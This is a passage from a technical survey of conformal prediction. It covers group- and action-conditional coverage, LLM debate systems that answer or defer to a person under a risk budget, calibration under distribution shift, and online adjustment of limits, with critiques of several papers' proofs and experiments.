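*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Any method can achieve this by limiting miscoverage to 0.5% in the whole population, because a miss rate above 5% in such a subgroup would push the overall rate above 0.5%. This takes at least 199 calibration examples and usually leads to very large sets. For numerical outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better.

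The guarantee is so hard to meet because it applies to arbitrary groups, including patients who have nothing in common except that the sets tend to fail for them. A patient normally cares about coverage among similar people, which is a weaker requirement.

### Separate thresholds for known groups

If the designers choose the groups in advance, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each group using only that group's examples. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the rank argument then applies within each group, so coverage in each group is at least $1-\alpha$.

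Groups can also be defined by the right answer, even though it isn't available to the robot yet. To decide whether a message's prediction set should include "spam", Vovk compares the message only with calibration messages that were spam. This evened out the error rates across groups but produced slightly more ambiguous sets.

| | One threshold | A threshold for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Right label missing, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
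| Right label missing, ordinary email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Right label missing, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |

The main drawback is that each group needs enough calibration data of its own. Vovk advises against letting a typical group shrink below about 100 examples. Suppose the designers divide 400 examples equally among ten groups and want a risk of at most 15% in a given group for 99% of calibration sets. The exact binomial condition allowed 43 misses among all 400 examples, but it allows none among a group's 40. The threshold for each group is then its lowest calibration score, and the average risk is only 1/41, or 2.4%. If the designers want the 99% to hold for all ten groups at once and split the 1% error probability equally among them, 40 examples per group are too few to exclude any action.

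Groups may overlap, since a person can be both left-handed and over 60. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold, at a slightly stricter level, for every sufficiently large group that contains the new situation, and use the most cautious of these thresholds. This also works for infinitely many groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. How well it works depends on the *VC dimension* of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For balls in a space of $d$ measurements, the VC dimension is $d+1$.

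The intervals are close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is far below $gn/(\ln n)^2$, where $g$ is the smallest group's share of the population and $n$ is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a smallest group of 10%, $gn/(\ln n)^2$ is only about 2, so the result is mainly relevant to much larger calibration sets.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists another way to weaken the requirement. Designers choose functions $h$ that give each situation a weight and require that

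$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\mathbf{1}[\text{covered}] - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0.$$

If $h$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is coverage within that group. Other choices of $h$ allow gradual boundaries, for example weights that increase with a patient's age.

### A limit for each action

Someone whom a hospital sends home without treatment wants to know how often that particular decision is wrong. Dividing the overall limit by the share of such decisions gives only a weak bound, as the calculation for singletons showed. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, instead calibrate for each action separately. They use the outcome sets and promised utilities of Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), and require for every action $a$ that

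$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X) \mid a(X)=a\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ordinary group thresholds don't work here because nobody can sort the calibration examples into groups before the outcome sets determine the actions. Making the sets larger for untreated patients moves some of those patients into the group that gets more tests. Both groups then need new thresholds, which can move patients again.

RAC had a single price for coverage, $\beta$. The new method, AC-RAC, has a price $\beta_a$ for each action. In every situation, it chooses the coverage $t$ that maximizes

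$$\text{promise}(x,t) + \beta_{a(x,t)}\,\big(t-(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $a(x,t)$ is the action that allows the highest promise at that coverage. If too many untreated patients have outcomes outside their sets, a higher price for "no action" makes those sets larger or leads to a different action.

AC-RAC adds the new patient to the calibration examples with each possible diagnosis in turn. Each time, it fits its parameters by minimizing a *pinball loss*, which weights misses and excess coverage so that, at an ordinary minimum, the sets cover at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the examples for each action. The final set includes a diagnosis if the set built with that diagnosis's parameters contains it.

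Zhu and colleagues state a finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data, but the proof appears to have two gaps. First, the loss jumps when a price change moves an example to another action, and a minimum at such a jump need not satisfy the condition the proof uses. Second, the proof groups the new patient by the action that follows from the prices for the true diagnosis, but the theorem concerns the action chosen from the final set, which combines results for all diagnoses. The two actions should rarely differ when there are many calibration examples, but the proof doesn't show that they are always the same.

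The experiments use the chest X-rays and utilities from the earlier RAC study, with a limit of 5%. The table shows how often each method chose each action.

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 44.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 53.7% |
| RAC | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% |
| AC-RAC | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% |

Critical errors, in which the chosen action was highly harmful for the patient, fell from 3.99% with RAC to 0.35% with AC-RAC. Much of this improvement probably comes from ordering more tests for nine patients in ten. The average set grew only slightly, from 3.25 to 3.37 diagnoses, but it was already close to the maximum of four. In the film experiment, AC-RAC also made substantially fewer critical errors, with a similar worst-case utility.

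Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when an action becomes rare in the calibration data. Coverage for that action stayed at about 93% with their method, compared with 87% for RAC and a target of 95%. Their method's shortfall could be due to chance if the figures come from one split of the data, but the test still doesn't confirm the guarantee.

### Reliability estimated from similar past cases

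A limit for each action still averages over everyone who receives that action. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, estimate reliability from the past cases most similar to the new one. Their system uses the same three language models and four rounds of debate as Conformal Social Choice. After each round, it records the averaged probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up.

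The system looks up the $k$ calibration debates with the most similar numbers and calculates the share $\hat q_k$ in which the leading answer was right. It then subtracts two margins:

$$L_k = \hat q_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The first margin, $b_k$, allows for differences in reliability between the neighbours and the new case. The second allows for chance variation in a sample of $k$ debates. It contains a 12 because the system can choose among three neighbourhood sizes (128, 256 and 512) in each of four rounds. The bound holds for all twelve combinations at once, so the system, unlike Conformal Social Choice, can stop the debate early without losing the guarantee.

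The user sets a budget for the probability that the system acts and is wrong. The budget has three parts: $\delta$ for the chance that the lower bound is too high, $\varepsilon$ for relevant information that the two numbers leave out, and the remainder $r$ for ordinary errors. The system answers once the highest $L_k$ reaches $1-r$. If this never happens, a person takes over.

These bounds don't contradict the impossibility result because they also assume that $b_k$ is large enough and that $\varepsilon$ covers the missing information. Wang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 and provide diagnostics that can reveal a poor choice, though passing them doesn't prove that the choice is good.

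The margins also rule out strict limits. Wang and colleagues use $\delta = 0.03$, which makes the sampling margin 7.7 percentage points even with 512 neighbours. If all 512 past answers were right, the lower bound would still be only about 92%, so the system can never act when the total budget is below about 12.7%.

The budgets in the main experiments are much larger than that.

| Benchmark | Error rate after the final round | Budget for wrong actions | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
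|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |

In every row the budget exceeds the error rate, so a system that answered every question after the final round would also have stayed within budget. Wang and colleagues chose each budget to let their method answer as many questions as possible while using at most 10% of the budget on held-out training data. The low usage they emphasize, 9% to 12% of the budget, largely reflects that choice.

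They also tuned simple thresholds to answer the same share of questions, and the answers' accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. They claim their procedure has the advantage of letting the user declare a budget first and get a stopping rule from it, without searching for a threshold on each task. On the smallest benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, the procedure selected budgets of 77% and 76%, which they treat as a sign of too little data. On MuSR, the system answered questions in only two of ten data splits.

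### When new situations differ from the calibration data

In the example with easy and hard situations, suppose the share of hard ones grows from 10% to 30% after calibration. The miscoverage risk rises to $0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 33.5\%$, although nothing has changed within either group. Separate thresholds for the two groups would have prevented this, because if the risk is at most 15% in each group, it is at most 15% in any mixture of them.

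The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here it is 0.2 because of the change in the share of hard situations. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the result that coverage can fall by at most this distance. The bound is therefore $14.5\% + 20\% = 34.5\%$, barely above the actual risk.

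Conditions can also change during calibration, as when a person tires over the afternoon. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) handles this with fixed weights, which can be larger for recent examples. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the new situation's weight $w_{n+1}$ sum to one, and the designers choose the highest threshold at which

$$\text{total weight of the missed examples} + w_{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

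With equal weights, this is the usual calibration rule. Let $Z$ be the list of calibration examples followed by the new situation, and let $Z^i$ be the same list with example $i$ and the new situation swapped. The miscoverage risk is then at most

$$\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i),$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* rests on the fact that a swap can change the probability of any event, including a miss, by at most this distance. For exchangeable data a swap changes nothing and the sum is zero. Otherwise, small weights on outdated examples keep the sum low, but they also leave fewer examples with a real influence on the threshold.

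Designers can rarely calculate this bound, because estimating total variation without knowing the distributions is impractical. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If all old scores ended in an odd digit and all new ones in an even digit, the total variation distance would be 1 even if the scores were otherwise almost identical. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which would be tiny here. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound can't guarantee any coverage, but the new bound still allows 90%.

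If the designers know how the distribution has changed, they can correct for it by giving each calibration example a weight equal to the new frequency of its kind of situation divided by the old frequency. When hard situations go from 10% to 30%, each hard example gets a weight of 3 and each easy one a weight of $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 400 examples weighted this way carry about as much information as 277 equally weighted ones.

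Weighting cannot correct for situations that never occurred during calibration. The ratios must also be correct. Hultberg and colleagues give a guarantee for known ratios but leave the effect of incorrect ratios as an open problem.

### Adjusting the limit after each decision

When nobody can predict the change, the robot can react to its misses. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed limit with a working limit $\alpha_t$ that moves after every decision:

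$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

This rule adjusts the working limit, whereas the online update of Si and colleagues adjusts the threshold. In both, "miss" is 1 or 0 and the step size $\gamma$ is small. A miss lowers the working limit, which tends to make later sets larger.

Adding up the updates shows why this works. After $T$ decisions, the working limit has moved by $\gamma$ times the difference between $\alpha T$ and the number of misses. It can't move far, because below zero the robot keeps every action and can't miss, and above one it keeps none and must miss. Therefore

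$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, but it is only useful after many decisions. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the right side is $171/T$. After 400 decisions the bound still allows a miss rate of 58%, and it takes 3,420 decisions to guarantee a rate within five percentage points of the target. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the number of decisions needed but makes the working limit less stable.

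The guarantee also covers only the long-run frequency of misses. A robot whose sets included every action in 17 of every 20 decisions and no actions in the other three would have a miss rate of 15%, but its sets would be useless. The misses may also all occur in the same kind of situation.

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a robot arm with seven joints that a person steers with a joystick. A neural network predicts a range for each joint's intended velocity, and the updates widen or narrow these ranges as the user's data arrive. Very wide ranges serve as a warning that the robot may have misinterpreted the user's input. In their experiments, this warning detected uncertain inputs but couldn't distinguish differences in people's preferences from imprecise training examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually run for a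 limited time, whereas the guarantee applies over the long run.

The robot also needs feedback on whether each prediction set contained the right action. Zhao and colleagues have the user label the intended movements. A sorting robot that acts alone and receives no correction may never detect its mistakes.

### Adjusting the decision rule itself

Lekeufack and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the prediction set and adjust the decision rule directly. The designers provide a family of rules with one setting $c$ that controls how bold they are, such as the speed at which a delivery robot passes pedestrians. After each decision, the robot observes a loss $L_t$ and updates the setting:

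$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\,(\alpha - L_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. The robot becomes more cautious after a high loss and less cautious after a low one. The update uses only the consequences of the robot's actions, so nobody has to define or record an optimal action.

The same addition of updates gives

$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_T}{T} = \alpha + \frac{c_1 - c_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

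The average loss therefore stays near $\alpha$ as long as $c$ can't fall indefinitely, which requires some setting cautious enough to keep losses below $\alpha$. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the robot stands still, causing no loss, whenever $c$ is zero or less. Then $c$ can never drop below $-\eta(1-\alpha)$. If $c$ starts at 0.8, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the average loss over 1,000 decisions is at most 11.7%.

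If a moving robot takes several steps to stop, losses can continue after the setting has reached zero, so the bound needs an extra allowance. The method also learns only from past losses, so it suits frequent minor losses better than collisions. Zhu and colleagues point out that it works within a predefined family of rules and doesn't search for the best policy.

### Recalibrating on growing data

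Even when conditions don't change, designers who keep adding examples and recalibrating need more than a correction for a single calibration set. With $\delta = 0.01$, that correction keeps the permitted number of misses about 2.3 standard deviations below its expected value. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, random variation eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard deviations if recalibration continues indefinitely.

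Measured in standard deviations, the anytime-valid correction of Hultberg and colleagues therefore grows slowly. For a limit of 0.15 and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 4.0 standard deviations at 400 examples and 4.5 at 40,000. As a share of the examples, it still shrinks, roughly like $\sqrt{(\ln \ln n)/n}$. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no correction fixed in advance can shrink at a faster rate and stay valid at all sample sizes.

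The table gives the share of calibration examples that may miss, calculated from their formula and, for a single calibration set, from the binomial condition.

| Examples | Single calibration | Every calibration size at once |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| 4,000 | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| 40,000 | 14.6% | 14.2% |

The anytime-valid formula's disadvantage is greatest at the start. With these settings, the robot needs 60 examples before it can exclude any action, compared with 29 for a single calibration. Designers who won't deploy the robot before it has 400 examples can tune the formula to start there, which raises the number of misses allowed at 400 from 31 to 36. If they plan at most 20 recalibrations, they can instead divide $\delta$ by 20 and use the binomial condition each time, which allows 37 misses at 400 examples. The anytime-valid formula is therefore most useful when designers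 don't know how often they will recalibrate.

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, although Hultberg and colleagues also give a version for known shifts in the distribution. A robot that records the right action only when it asks for help would break this assumption. It would collect mostly ambiguous cases and none in which it acted alone and was wrong. To avoid this, a person could check a random sample of all situations, including those in which the robot didn't ask.
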